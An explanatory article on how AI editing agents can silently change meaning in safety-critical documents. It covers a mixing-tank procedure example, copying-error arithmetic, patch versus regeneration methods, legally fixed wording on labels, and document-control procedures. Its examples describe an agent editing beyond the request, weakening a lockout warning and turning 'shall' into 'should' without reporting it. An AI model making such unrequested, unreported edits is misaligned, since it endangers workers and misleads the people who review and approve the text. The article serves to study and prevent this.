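# When AI systems must leave text unchanged in safety-critical documents

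## How an AI edit can change text nobody asked it to change

An editing agent is an AI system that changes an existing document or file on a person's instruction. Such agents now work inside word processors and programming tools, where people mostly ask for routine changes such as shortening a passage, fixing grammar or updating dates. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, a guide to the company's Claude add-in for Microsoft Word, lists "Tighten this paragraph and drop the passive voice" among its sample requests. A study with data up to mid-2025 found that writing accounts for 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT, according to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University. In about two-thirds of those writing messages, users ask the chatbot to edit, criticise or summarise existing text.

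An AI agent can change more text than it was asked to. When it changes the meaning of a passage, and neither the request nor the agent's reply mentions the change, the result is a silent semantic change. These changes are more serious in a warning or an operating procedure than in a newsletter because they can remove a protection, and the person who relied on it is usually not the one who requested the edit. Some passages should therefore be protected text, which an agent may not change without approval from whoever is responsible for it.

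### An invented example: the mixing tank

Suppose a factory keeps a maintenance procedure for a mixing tank. The tank has an agitator, a motor-driven paddle that stirs the contents, and a hatch wide enough for a person to climb through. The procedure contains a warning, a test requirement, the text of the tank's hazard label, and an extract from the motor controller's program. Technicians use a file-comparison tool to check that extract against the program on the controller. A supervisor asks an editing agent to "tidy the language" of the file and gets back a version that reads well.

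| Passage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout warning | WARNING: Before opening the hatch, switch off the agitator at its isolator and lock the isolator in the off position. The stop button does not isolate the motor. | Before opening the hatch, make sure the agitator is switched off. |
| Test requirement | The tank shall be tested at 8.5 bar every 12 months. | The tank should be tested at 8.5 bar every 12 months. |
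| Hazard label | Causes severe skin burns and eye damage. | Can cause serious burns to the skin and eyes. |
| Controller comment | Agitator must not start unless the hatch switch is closed. Someone may be inside the tank. | Agitator start: hatch switch. |

The edited warning no longer requires a lock. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, which applies to American workplaces, defines lockout as fixing a device such as a padlock to the switch or valve that cuts off the energy, so that nobody can run the machine until the lock comes off. The standard expressly excludes push buttons and selector switches from the devices that count as cutting off the energy, because they act only on the control circuit. A technician who presses the stop button and climbs into the machine has still followed the edited procedure as written.

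The edit changed "shall" to "should" in the test requirement. "Shall" normally marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a manager short of time could now read the annual test as optional. The pressure and the interval are unchanged, so a proofreader who checks only the figures will find nothing wrong.

The change to the label is a different kind of loss, because chemicals law sets the wording of that sentence and the tidier version is no longer the legal wording. The new sentence is also slightly weaker, because the edit replaced "causes" with "can cause".

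The controller comment explains an interlock, which is logic that blocks a dangerous action until a stated condition is met. The edit removed the reason for the interlock but left the logic unchanged, so the agitator still cannot start with the hatch open. An engineer who revises the program in three years will see a start condition with no mention of a person in the tank, and may mistake it for leftover code.

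### Three meanings of "unchanged"

The supervisor could have added "but leave the safety text unchanged". That instruction would have helped, though it can mean any of three things.

A computer stores a file as a sequence of bytes. In the strictest sense, text is unchanged only if every byte matches the original, including those for spaces and line breaks. A program can check this instantly, without any judgement about the subject.

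A looser standard, identical words, requires the same words, figures and punctuation in the same order but allows the layout to differ. A program can check this too, after removing the spacing and formatting.

Two texts can use different words and still have equivalent meaning, so long as a competent reader would do the same things under the same conditions. Checking this takes knowledge of the subject. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) scores edits to professional documents with a benchmark called DELEGATE-52, which treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same but a change from 200 g to 800 g as serious damage.

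In the tank procedure, the controller extract must stay identical byte for byte, including its comment. Technicians use software to compare it with the installed program, and a stray space would show up as a difference that somebody has to investigate or, worse, gets used to dismissing. The hazard label must keep the same words, though the printer may break the sentence over two lines.

The test requirement can be reworded only if its meaning stays the same. "The tank must be tested at 8.5 bar every 12 months" would be acceptable. Giving the pressure as 850 kilopascals would also preserve the meaning, although a technician whose gauge reads in bar would have to convert it. "Once each calendar year" would not be acceptable, because it would allow one test in January and the next in December of the following year, 23 months later.

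The lockout warning can also be reworded if its meaning stays the same, and a good editor could probably cut a third of it. The shorter version has to keep the isolator, the lock and the remark about the stop button. Changing the wording to "secure the isolator" would be a mistake, because a worker could secure it with a tag, and OSHA treats tags as warnings that don't physically restrain the isolator as a lock does. The factory may still choose to require the exact wording of both sentences, because that is much easier to check.

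### Regeneration and patching

How likely an edit is to disturb text outside the request depends partly on how the agent makes it. There are two basic methods.

In regeneration, the agent writes the whole document out again. The software gives the language model the old document and the request, both split into tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model then produces the new document one token at a time, choosing each based on the old document, the request and what it has produced so far. The software saves this output in place of the old file. The model therefore rewrites even the paragraphs that were meant to stay the same, and they match the original only if it reproduces them correctly.

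A patch is an edit in the form of a replacement for a named passage. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for a tool that developers can give to Claude, describes the usual sequence:

1. The model asks to view the file, and the developer's program returns its contents.
2. The model sends back two strings, the old text and the new text that should replace it.
3. The program searches the file for the old text, which must match exactly, down to spaces and indentation.
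4. If the old text occurs once, the program swaps in the new text and saves the file. If it occurs nowhere, or in several places, the program should return an error and change nothing.

OpenAI's *Apply Patch* divides the work similarly. The model proposes changes, and the developer's application makes them and reports whether each one succeeded. In both designs, ordinary software handles the rest of the file, so the model never has to reproduce it.

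Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, put the difference formally. Let *C* be the stored text and *C′* the text after the edit. An edit format is a pair of functions, Diff, which writes the edit down, and Patch, which applies it, such that

Patch(*C*, Diff(*C*, *C′*)) = *C′*.

Regeneration is the special case in which Diff(*C*, *C′*) is *C′*, the entire new text. Patch then returns *C′* without using the stored text *C*. A true patch copies everything outside the named passages directly from *C*.

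Patching need not make edits worse, but their quality depends heavily on how the patch locates the text to change. Cheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter programming model on several edit formats and averaged its results over five sets of code-editing tasks. The model solved 57% of tasks at the first attempt when it rewrote whole files, but 14% when it wrote minimal patches with line numbers, because models are poor at producing exact line numbers. It solved 54% with patches that quoted at least three lines of surrounding text, and matched full rewriting at 57% with patches that replaced whole functions.

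For the mixing tank, though, patching would have offered only limited protection. "Tidy the language" invites changes to nearly every sentence, and all four changes in the table could have arrived as valid patches, each with old text that matched exactly once. A patch preserves the text it doesn't name, but it doesn't stop the agent from naming text it should have left alone, such as the lockout warning. A request that touches most of a file also weakens the financial case for patching, since a long list of replacements can take more tokens than a fresh copy. Cheng and colleagues trained models to pick whichever form was shorter, which is a sensible rule for saving money but ignores what the file contains. An agent with patching tools can also usually still regenerate a whole file. OpenAI's tool, for example, can delete a file and create one from its full contents.

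### The arithmetic of copying

Regeneration carries a further risk that has nothing to do with how the agent interprets the request. Suppose that the model copies each token correctly with probability 0.9999, which is one slip in 10,000. The tank procedure and its appendices run to 5,000 tokens, or something like 3,700 English words. The chance that all of them come back intact is

0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.61.

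A model that copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time would make at least one unrequested change in about 39% of 5,000-token documents. At 20,000 tokens, 14% of copies would be intact. Regenerating a 5,000-token document ten times in succession would leave it intact less than 1% of the time. For a 99% chance of copying it intact once, the model could make no more than about one error per 500,000 tokens.

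At the original error rate, a 100-token patch has a 99% chance of containing no errors. Errors in the quoted old text are also less dangerous, because they normally make the search fail, and a failed search is visible.

The 61% figure assumes that an error at one token does not affect the chance of an error at another, and that the error rate is the same for every kind and length of text. Experiments on copying give reason to doubt both assumptions.

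In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 11 openly available models lists of long decimal numbers to copy into a short program. With 100 numbers, 41% of 2,200 runs were perfect, but with 300 or 500 numbers, none of 4,400 runs was. The best model copied all 100 numbers in every run. At a constant error rate, it should have copied nearly all the 300-number lists perfectly, but it reproduced only 74% of their numbers on average. Haque and colleagues therefore call the independence model, which assumes a constant error rate, optimistic, though they could not rule out that a limit on output length cut some of the copies short. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the test is better evidence of how errors increase with list length than of current systems' error rates.

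How accurately a model copies text depends on the content as well as the length. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models that copied random strings accurately failed on repetitive ones. When given 300 identical characters to copy, the model Qwen3.5 sometimes returned too many, sometimes too few and sometimes none. A procedure with long columns of identical readings may therefore be harder to copy than its prose suggests.

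When a model copies text, it assigns a score to every possible next token at each step. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the scores of the correct token and the highest-scoring alternative. The gap was wide for most correctly copied tokens and narrow where errors occurred. Typical errors included a plausible wrong token in the middle of an otherwise faithful passage and extra text after the point where the copy should have stopped. The detailed measurements come from a small model, Qwen3-8B, but the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro also returned only 56% of requested contract clauses exactly, in a task that included finding the clause and putting it into a structured format.

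Uneven risk across words alone barely changes the 61%. If all of the 0.5 errors expected in 5,000 tokens came from five doubtful words, each with a 10% chance of going wrong, the document would come back intact 59% of the time. Clustering errors in a few documents has a larger effect. If one document in twenty contained ten errors and the rest none, the average error rate would be the same, but 95% of documents would be intact. An error rate that rises with length would instead leave fewer documents intact. The 61% is best taken as an illustration of how quickly small risks add up.

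Where the errors occur probably matters more for safety than how many there are. An AI could easily write "should" for "shall" in a test requirement, or replace one digit with another in a pressure. A reader would notice a misspelt "agitator" but not these errors.

Software made substitutions of this kind well before language models. In July 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and found that the areas printed in some of the rooms had changed. He noticed only because the scanned plan gave one room 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it 14. In a cost table from another scan, a 65 had become an 85. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* explains that, to save space, the machines stored one image for patches of the page that looked alike and reused it, sometimes matching a 6 with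 an 8. The substituted digits were crisp and correctly aligned. In August, Xerox (2013) acknowledged that scans could contain substituted characters, called this unlikely at the factory settings, and promised a patch to eliminate it in all modes. By then the bug was eight years old, and hundreds of thousands of machines of the affected models were in use.

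## What the law says about fixed wording

For some sentences, a legislature or regulator has already decided whether changing a word matters. These rules fall into three classes, depending on who wrote the words and who can revise them.

Prescribed wording is text that a law or regulation sets out and requires word for word, such as the health warning on an American wine bottle. Approved wording is text that a company drafts and a regulator accepts, after which the company can change it only by a set procedure. Most of the information supplied with a prescription drug is approved wording. In other cases, the law supplies a model text that companies can vary within stated limits, as with some of the advice on chemical labels in the United States.

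| Class | Who may change the words | By what step | What an agent should do about an apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed wording | The legislature or agency that made the rule | A new law or regulation | Leave the words alone, compare them with the official text in force, and report any difference |
| Approved wording | The company, with the regulator's acceptance | An application or, for some changes, a notice | Leave the words alone, compare them with the last approved version, and report any difference |
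| Wording that may vary within limits | The company responsible for the document | Its own decision, if the change passes the test in the rule | Propose a correction and name the other documents that would have to match |

### Prescribed wording

Since November 1989, bottlers have had to put a warning about pregnancy, driving and health on every container of alcoholic drink for sale in the United States. Congress wrote the warning into the Alcoholic Beverage Labeling Act of 1988, and the regulation (27 CFR 16.21) repeats it. *Part 16—Alcoholic Beverage Health Warning Statement*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the text as of 15 June 2026. A label without the warning cannot get official approval. A company that breaks the rules also risks a civil penalty, with each day counted as a separate offence. Congress first capped the penalty at $10,000, and it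 now rises with inflation.

The bottler cannot revise the warning, and neither can TTB, the Treasury bureau that enforces the rule, or the Surgeon General, whose advice the warning cites. In January 2025 Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, called for the label to mention that alcohol raises the risk of cancer. Seventeen months later the warning in force still did not mention it. An editing agent asked to update a label's health information could therefore make the label unlawful by writing a more accurate sentence. Adding text can also be a problem. TTB (2021) has a policy of not approving another country's health warning alongside the American one, because drinkers may get different information from the two.

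Prescribed sentences sometimes differ in ways that look careless. An airliner's maintenance instructions include a section called Airworthiness Limitations, which lists compulsory inspections and replacement times for parts. Appendix H25.4 of the US rules for large aeroplanes (14 CFR Part 25) requires a set statement that the FAA, the aviation regulator, has approved that section. In the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, the statement has "FAA-approved" near the beginning and "FAA approved" at the end. The equivalent statement for small aeroplanes, on the same website, has no hyphen in either place, lacks a comma and cites the regulations by a different name.

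An agent asked to make a manufacturer's manuals consistent would probably use one version of the wording in all of them. The FAA seems unlikely to act over a hyphen, but the manufacturer gains nothing from the change, and changing the name of the cited regulations would be more awkward.

Chemical labels give the clearest reason for fixing single words. The United Nations maintains a common system for classifying chemicals, known as the GHS, in which each kind and degree of hazard has its own sentence. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, adopts these hazard statements in Appendix C to its Hazard Communication Standard, and the EU adopts them in its CLP Regulation. ILPI's *Allocation of Label Elements (Mandatory)*, a copy of Appendix C on a commercial safety website, shows how the wording tracks the classification:

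- A chemical is "Fatal if swallowed" in the two most dangerous categories, "Toxic if swallowed" in the next and "Harmful if swallowed" in the last.
- Where repeated exposure harms the organs, the statement begins "Causes damage to organs" in Category 1 and "May cause damage to organs" in Category 2.
- For cancer, "May cause cancer" marks the higher category, and the lower one is "Suspected of causing cancer".

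"May cause" is thus the weaker wording for organ damage and the stronger one for cancer. An editor cannot tell this from the ordinary meaning of the words.

Appendix C requires the text of every applicable hazard statement to appear on the label. Suppliers may combine statements if the label still conveys all the hazards, and may omit a statement if they can show that it is inappropriate for the chemical. They have no general permission to use synonyms. In the EU, REACH Online's *Article 21*, a copy of the relevant part of CLP, likewise requires hazard statements "worded in accordance with Annex III". Every statement also has a code, such as H314 for "Causes severe skin burns and eye damage", but *Codification of Hazard Statements*, the GHS annex that lists the codes, says they are for reference and should not replace the text.

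### When the official text contains the error

An agent that finds something odd in prescribed wording may have found a real mistake. OSHA published a large revision of its Hazard Communication Standard in May 2024 and has corrected it twice since. In the first correction, OSHA (2024) replaced the hazard statements for chemicals under pressure because it had accidentally inserted the ones for aerosols. The second, *Hazard Communication Standard; Corrections* (OSHA, 2026), restored the missing words "and large quantities" to an instruction that begins "In case of major fire".

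For well over a year, a label with the full fire instruction did not match the regulation. An agent that compared the two would have flagged the label. An agent with permission to fix mismatches would have deleted the words that OSHA had meant to include, which would have changed the conditions under which workers should follow the instruction.

OSHA also removed some stray slashes. In Appendix C, a slash between two phrases means that the supplier must choose between them, so "Ground and /bond container" could be read as a choice between grounding and bonding. Grounding connects a container to the earth, while bonding connects it to the equipment receiving the liquid so that no spark jumps between them. Someone who knows the slash rule but not the chemistry might "correct" the phrase by dropping one of these measures.

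Other errors are harmless and obvious. The 2024 revision has "inder" for "under" and "termperatures" for "temperatures" in its table of compressed and liquefied gases. OSHA's second round of corrections fixed both but left out "becuase" in the same table. The punctuation of the new statements for chemicals under pressure is harder to judge. Two have a full stop before the explosion warning, and the third has a colon. The difference could be another error, but only OSHA can settle that.

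An agent also has to know whether it is looking at the official text. ILPI's copy of Appendix C has "iriformation" for "information" in a note on carcinogens, the kind of mistake software makes when it reads a scanned page. It also ends the statement for one division of explosives at "projection", where the UN version has "projection hazard". Nobody can tell from that page alone whether OSHA or a copyist dropped the word. The eCFR is a much better reference, but it too carries a notice that it is not an official legal edition.

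The required wording can also change. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2008), the EU's own publication of CLP, lists a consolidated version of 1 May 2026, so a copy saved a few years ago may be out of date. In the United States, suppliers of chemical mixtures have until 2027 to move from OSHA's 2012 label rules to the revised ones. A label that differs from the current text may therefore be lawful under the earlier version. An agent is most useful when it quotes both the document and the official text, gives the date of the official version it used, and leaves the decision to the person responsible for the label. If the official text looks wrong, that person can write to the regulator.

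### Approved wording

The rules for US prescription drugs are the most detailed on how a company may revise words that a regulator has accepted. Under 21 CFR 314.70, the route depends on the kind of change:

| Change to the labelling | When the company may use the new words |
|---|---|
| Major: most changes, including nearly all changes to the "Highlights" summary at the top | After the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them |
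| Safety-related: for example, adding or strengthening a warning because of newly acquired information | Once the FDA has received the company's application, without waiting for a decision |
| Editorial or similarly minor | At once, with a note in the next annual report to the FDA |

The middle route exists so that doctors can learn about new dangers quickly. To strengthen a warning this way, the company needs new information, which can include a new analysis of old data. For a warning about a side effect, it also needs adequate evidence that the drug is the cause. If an AI agent changes "should not" to "must not" because the sentence reads better, the change doesn't meet these requirements, so the company would normally have to get approval first. It would normally need prior approval for a rewrite that softens a warning, too.

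The editorial route allows a company to fix a spelling mistake without asking permission, so it seems to suit an editing agent. However, it can be hard to decide which changes count as editorial. A missing "not" is a typing error, yet restoring it reverses a medical instruction. An agent can point out the missing word, but someone at the company who is responsible for the labelling has to choose the route.

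The agent should also check whether the last approved version contains the error. If it doesn't, the error was introduced later, and restoring the approved words needs no new approval. The agent should still report the error, because the company may have printed or published the faulty version. If the approved version does contain the error, the company has to use one of the three routes.

The rules are even stricter for generic drugs. Federal law requires a generic's labelling to be the same as the original's, with limited exceptions such as the manufacturer's name. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered what happens when that shared text is inadequate. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. They sued the manufacturers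 under state law for failing to give a stronger warning.

Small differences in wording mattered in the history of that warning. From 1985 the drug's information leaflet said that treatment beyond 12 weeks "cannot be recommended", because nobody had evaluated it. In 2004 the FDA approved a request from the original drug's maker to add that treatment "should not exceed 12 weeks". In 2009 the agency ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. A copy-editor with no medical background might well treat the 1985 and 2004 phrases as interchangeable and prefer the shorter one.

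The Court ruled against the women by five votes to four. It accepted the FDA's view that a generic manufacturer could use the safety route only to match a change to the original drug's label, not to strengthen a warning on its own. Since state law required a safer label and federal law barred the company from writing one, federal law prevailed. The four dissenting justices objected that the manufacturers could at least have asked the FDA for a change. The FDA proposed in 2013 to let generic companies strengthen their own warnings, but withdrew the proposal in 2018. So even if an agent working for a generic manufacturer is right that a warning is too weak, the company still has to print it unchanged while it raises the matter with the FDA.

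The manufacturer drafts most of a pesticide label, but 40 CFR 152.44 generally requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve an amended label before anyone sells the product with it. A neighbouring section lets the agency accept some minor changes with only a notice, or without one. Part 156 prescribes certain phrases, including "Keep Out of Reach of Children" and a signal word that depends on how toxic the product is. An agent editing a label therefore cannot apply the same rule to all of its text.

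The approved part of a pesticide label also binds whoever uses the product, because federal law forbids using a pesticide in a way inconsistent with its labelling. EPA guidance from 2000 therefore separates mandatory statements, with words like "must" and "do not", from advisory ones, with words like "should". If an agent changes "Do not spray near open water" to "Avoid spraying near open water", it may turn an enforceable prohibition into advice.

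An aircraft flight manual can contain both approved and unapproved text. Under 14 CFR 25.1581, the FAA must approve the parts that give the aircraft's operating limitations, procedures and performance, and the manufacturer must keep those parts separate from the rest and clearly marked. An airline may add explanatory material, but it may not merge an approved limitation into that material, even if the two cover the same subject. An AI agent asked to remove repetition might do exactly that.

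Nuclear power has the strictest procedure of these examples. A US reactor's technical specifications set its safety limits, the equipment that must be working, and the tests that operators must carry out. They are part of the operating licence under 10 CFR 50.36, so the plant's owner must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence amendment under 10 CFR 50.90 to change them. Correcting an error also generally requires an amendment, although in 1986 the NRC gave this as an example of an amendment unlikely to raise significant safety concerns. The NRC's staff can fix a typing error by letter if it arose while they were issuing an earlier amendment.

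The same regulation requires the applicant to summarise the reasons for most of the specifications, but these reasons do not become part of the specifications. This is sensible because operators get a short, binding instruction, and an engineer who wants to change it years later can find out what it was for.

### Wording that may vary within limits

The precautionary statements below the hazard statement on a chemical label tell people how to handle the substance and what to do in an emergency. OSHA's 2012 rules, preserved in OSHA's *Appendix C to §1910.1200*, let suppliers combine these statements to save space but did not mention synonyms. In 2019, a supplier asked the agency whether it could omit irrelevant words, or rearrange and reword statements that were nearly alike. OSHA (2019) answered yes but described only rearranging and combining, which left it unclear how far a company could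 change the wording.

The 2024 revision settled this for precautionary statements. A comparison of the old and new rules, Oregon OSHA's *1910.1200 Hazard Communication* (2024), sets out the added paragraph, C.2.4.7. A supplier may depart from the model text if the change meets four conditions:

1. It is minor, such as a different spelling, a synonym or an equivalent term.
2. It helps to communicate safety information.
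3. It leaves the safety advice neither "diluted or compromised".
4. The supplier uses it consistently on the label and the safety data sheet, the longer document that accompanies the chemical.

The supplier decides whether a change is acceptable and does not need prior approval. Replacing "protective gloves" with "safety gloves" would probably be acceptable if "safety gloves" is the term the workers use. A change that only makes the wording sound more modern would not meet the second condition. An agent that edits one file at a time can breach the fourth condition by making an otherwise acceptable change to the label while leaving the old wording in the data sheet.

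For chemicals that can kill if inhaled, the 2012 version of Appendix C uses "Do not breathe" followed by a list that includes dust, gas and vapours. For less toxic ones, it uses "Avoid breathing" and the same list. A writer who replaces the first phrase with the second, perhaps to soften the tone, dilutes the warning by giving the advice for a less dangerous chemical. Likewise, "Call a poison center" leaves out the urgency if the model text begins with "Immediately".

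OSHA's response to objections to the 2024 revision suggests that it takes vagueness seriously. The agency wanted labels to specify whether disposal instructions applied to a chemical's container, its contents or both. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, saw no benefit in this and asked OSHA to allow more general wording. OSHA refused, saying workers need to know whether the container calls for the same caution as the contents. The decision was about what the model text should contain, so it isn't a direct interpretation of the new test, but it makes a shorter, vaguer rewrite harder to defend.

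Copying the model text exactly can be wrong too, because parts of it are a template. Slashes mark a choice, so "Wear protective gloves/protective clothing/eye protection/face protection" may become "Wear eye protection". Three dots mark where the supplier must add information. Square brackets surround words that belong on the label only in certain circumstances. For example, "In case of inadequate ventilation" may precede "wear respiratory protection" only if the supplier also explains what ventilation would be adequate. An agent that sees only the label can't know whether that explanation exists.

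The EU gives suppliers less freedom than OSHA does. Article 22 of CLP, as reproduced by REACH Online, requires precautionary statements to follow the wording in Annex IV. The introduction to REACH Online's *Annex IV* lets suppliers combine statements, with regard to clarity, and make the choices marked by slashes and brackets, but it has no counterpart to OSHA's allowance for synonyms. A drum labeled "safety gloves" could therefore be acceptable in Ohio but depart from the required text in Germany.

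OSHA's revision also renumbered a rule, which left an earlier reference to it out of date. The 2019 letter cites paragraph C.2.4.7 for the rule that a label with several similar statements must include the most stringent one. That rule is now C.2.4.8, and C.2.4.7 covers synonyms. An agent that followed the letter's citation to the current text would find permission to vary the words instead of the requirement to include the most stringent statement.

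### Breaking a rule with every word intact

The law specifies how the alcohol warning must look. The words "GOVERNMENT WARNING" must be in capitals and bold type, and nothing after them may be bold. On a standard wine bottle, the letters must be at least two millimetres high, with no more than 25 characters to the inch. The statement must be separate from all other information, and TTB wants it to run continuously. An agent that puts headings into sentence case would break the rule on capitals, and one that turns the two numbered sentences into a bulleted list would probably break the rule on continuous text. A comparison that ignores formatting would miss both changes.

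*Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (EUR-Lex, 2024) tightened the EU's rules on the appearance of chemical labels by adding detailed requirements, such as those for letter size and spacing. It has already been amended, so a designer needs to check which requirements apply on the day of printing.

In some documents, formatting carries part of the meaning. The NRC's standard technical specifications put defined terms in capitals, so changing "OPERABLE" to "operable" hides the fact that the word has a special definition. They also use indentation to show how conditions joined by "AND" and "OR" are grouped. If an agent removes the indentation, operators may no longer be able to tell whether they must complete both actions or only one.

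OSHA's Appendix C also relies on formatting. Bold marks the core words of a precautionary statement, which must appear on the label, while italics mark conditions for the label's author, which must be left off. Several of OSHA's 2026 corrections change only the formatting, including one that put "Use non-sparking tools" in bold. Pasting the appendix into a program that keeps only plain text removes the distinction before the agent makes any edits.

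Translation changes every word, so the law has to specify which translations are acceptable. For chemical hazards, Annex III of the EU's CLP Regulation gives each hazard statement in all the official languages, and the supplier looks up the right one. The official German for the tank's label is "Verursacht schwere Verätzungen der Haut und schwere Augenschäden". A fluent translator working from the English might well write "Hautverbrennungen" for skin burns, but that word usually suggests heat, whereas "Verätzungen" means burns from a corrosive chemical. The official German also repeats "schwere" (severe) before the eye damage, which the English does not. An agent translating prescribed wording should look up the official sentence, and if there isn't one, it should ask.

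American labeling rules generally require English. OSHA requires it on chemical labels and allows other languages alongside it. The EPA requires it on pesticide labels and applies the same standards to any version in another language. Congress has since required Spanish translations of the safety sections of pesticide labels, and the EPA publishes standard wording for these translations. If a drug label includes even one statement in a foreign language, FDA rules require all the mandatory information to appear in that language too.

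### The mixing tank under these rules

Of the four passages in the mixing-tank procedure, only the hazard label contains prescribed wording. The original sentence, "Causes severe skin burns and eye damage", must be restored on drums that leave an American factory and on products sold in the EU.

OSHA also lets an American employer label a tank that stays inside the workplace with other words or pictures that give general information about the hazards, as long as workers have the specifics immediately available elsewhere. The factory could therefore lawfully choose a different label, but that decision belongs to whoever runs its chemical safety programme, who would have to check what else the workers can see. Someone who asks the agent to tidy the language has not made that decision, so the agent should restore the sentence and mention the option if it seems useful.

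No law prescribes the wording of the lockout warning, but OSHA's lockout standard requires the procedure to include specific steps for shutting down, isolating and securing a machine, and for placing and removing the locks. "Make sure the agitator is switched off" includes none of these steps. Unless they appear elsewhere in the procedure, the edit has left the factory without instructions it is legally required to have.

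Who can change the test requirement depends on where the sentence came from. If the factory's engineer wrote it, the factory can revise it under its own approval procedures. If it repeats a permit condition, the factory may need the authority's consent. In a nuclear plant's technical specifications, replacing "shall" with "should" would require a licence amendment. The words would be the same in all three cases, so an agent needs the document's history, or a person who knows it, to tell which case applies.

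The comment in the controller program is not in any of the three classes. It gives the reason for the interlock, much as a nuclear plant's summary gives the reasons for its specifications, but no rule described here requires the factory to keep the comment's exact wording.

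## How regulated industries control changes to documents

No law fixes the wording of the mixing tank's lockout warning, so the factory can rewrite it. In a regulated industry, it would use document control, the procedures an organisation uses to review, approve, number, issue and withdraw versions of its documents. These procedures are much older than language models. They guard against engineers forgetting to update a related drawing and supervisors keeping an old copy, and they rely heavily on someone declaring what has changed.

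### One change, from request to withdrawal

Suppose the factory installs a pump beside the tank, so the wall now has two isolators. The warning tells technicians to switch off the agitator "at its isolator". A technician who nearly locked the wrong one asks for the text to read "at isolator 2". The maintenance engineer gives the file to an editing agent, which adds the number and also changes "shall" to "should" in the annual test requirement further down.

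Companies divide the work differently, but a change like this usually goes through nine steps:

1. **Request.** The technician states what should change and why. A document controller, who looks after the master copies, logs the request against the current version, revision 6. This catches changes that nobody needs and edits to an out-of-date copy.
2. **Impact assessment.** An engineer looks for everything else that depends on the wording, such as the sign on the wall, the training slides and the pump's own procedure. This catches a correct change that would contradict another document or need an outside body's consent.
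3. **Marked-up draft.** The author shows every insertion and deletion against revision 6. This catches changes outside the request.
4. **Technical review.** Somebody who knows the equipment, preferably not the author, walks to the wall and confirms that isolator 2 feeds the agitator. This catches text that is clear but wrong.
5. **Approval.** The manager responsible for the procedure signs it, often with the safety or quality department. This catches missing reviews and changes that the reviewer had no authority to accept.
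6. **New revision number.** The text becomes revision 7, with a line in the change history. This prevents two different texts from circulating under one number.
7. **Training.** Technicians learn about the change before it takes effect. This catches people who work from memory, and now and then an instruction that makes no sense on the shop floor.
8. **Issue.** The controller releases the approved file on a set date. A comparison with the signed version catches anything that changed after approval, for instance during final formatting.
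9. **Withdrawal.** The controller removes revision 6 from folders, noticeboards and shared drives, and keeps an archived copy. This catches the technician who would otherwise follow the old text.

People are most likely to notice the new "should" at step 3. After that, they mostly check the change they know about. The reviewer inspects the isolators, the manager reads "isolator number added" in the change history, and the training covers isolators.

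If the agent returned a clean file and the engineer wrote the summary from memory, there may be no accurate markup of the changes. The remaining steps then make the error harder to find, because the unmarked change in meaning gets a revision number and a manager's signature, and the document controller collects every copy in the factory that still has the correct word. The archived copy of revision 6 is then the only easy way to find out what happened.

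### The rules behind the steps

Few companies invented this sequence for themselves. Standards and regulations require most of it, though each covers a different part.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires when a document changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001:2015, clause 7.5.3 | Organisations that adopt this general quality-management standard | Control of changes, for example by version control, and protection against loss of integrity |
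| ISO 13485:2016, clause 4.2.4 | Makers of medical devices | Review and approval before issue, visible revision status, current versions where people work, and safeguards against using obsolete ones |
| 21 CFR 211.22 and 211.100 | Drug manufacture for the US market | Approval by the company's quality control unit of procedures and specifications that affect the product, including changes |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records and signatures under FDA rules | A time-stamped audit trail, and signatures that show who signed, when and for what purpose |
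| 29 CFR 1910.119(l) | US processes with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals | An assessment before the change, then training for the workers affected |
| 10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B, Criterion VI | US nuclear plants | Review for adequacy, approval by authorised staff, and use of the right document where the work takes place |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Changes to a US nuclear plant, or to its procedures, as its safety analysis report describes them | A decision on whether the change needs the regulator's prior approval |

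ISO 9001 is the loosest of the rules covered in this section. It requires an organisation to control changes to documents but doesn't specify how, so a small workshop could comply with a shared folder and a sensible file-naming rule. ISO planned a new edition for 2026, and a company that cites this requirement should check which edition its certificate covers.

The device standard, ISO 13485, goes further and specifies who may approve a change: the function that approved the original, or another designated function with access to the relevant background information. The FDA's revised device quality regulation made most of the standard binding in the United States on 2 February 2026. The FDA also added requirements, including a check of labels for accuracy before release.

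Criterion VI likewise requires the organisations that approved a nuclear document to review and approve changes to it, unless the plant's owner designates another organisation. The people who approved a sentence are the most likely to know why it is there. An editing agent usually receives the file and the request, but not the accident report that led somebody to add "The stop button does not isolate the motor". Without that report, both the agent and a reviewer can mistake the sentence for one that is safe to cut.

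In drug manufacturing, section 211.100 requires the quality control unit to review and approve written production procedures, "including any changes". The regulation makes no exception for small changes or for changes made by software. An AI edit to an approved mixing instruction therefore needs the unit's approval, even if it changes only one word.

OSHA's rule on hazardous processes covers changes to procedures as well as equipment. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the time it needs and who must authorise it. Better readability is a poor technical basis for altering a shutdown instruction. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. Because a sentence has no design specification, as a valve does, the employer has to decide for itself what counts as harmless rewording.

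Whether this rule covers the mixing tank depends on which chemical the tank holds and how much. OSHA's lockout standard applies to the maintenance work either way. It requires employers to retrain workers when a lockout procedure changes, and to have an authorised employee other than the ones using the procedure inspect it at least once a year. A careful inspector might notice that the edit removed the lock from the instruction, but this could happen up to a year after the edit.

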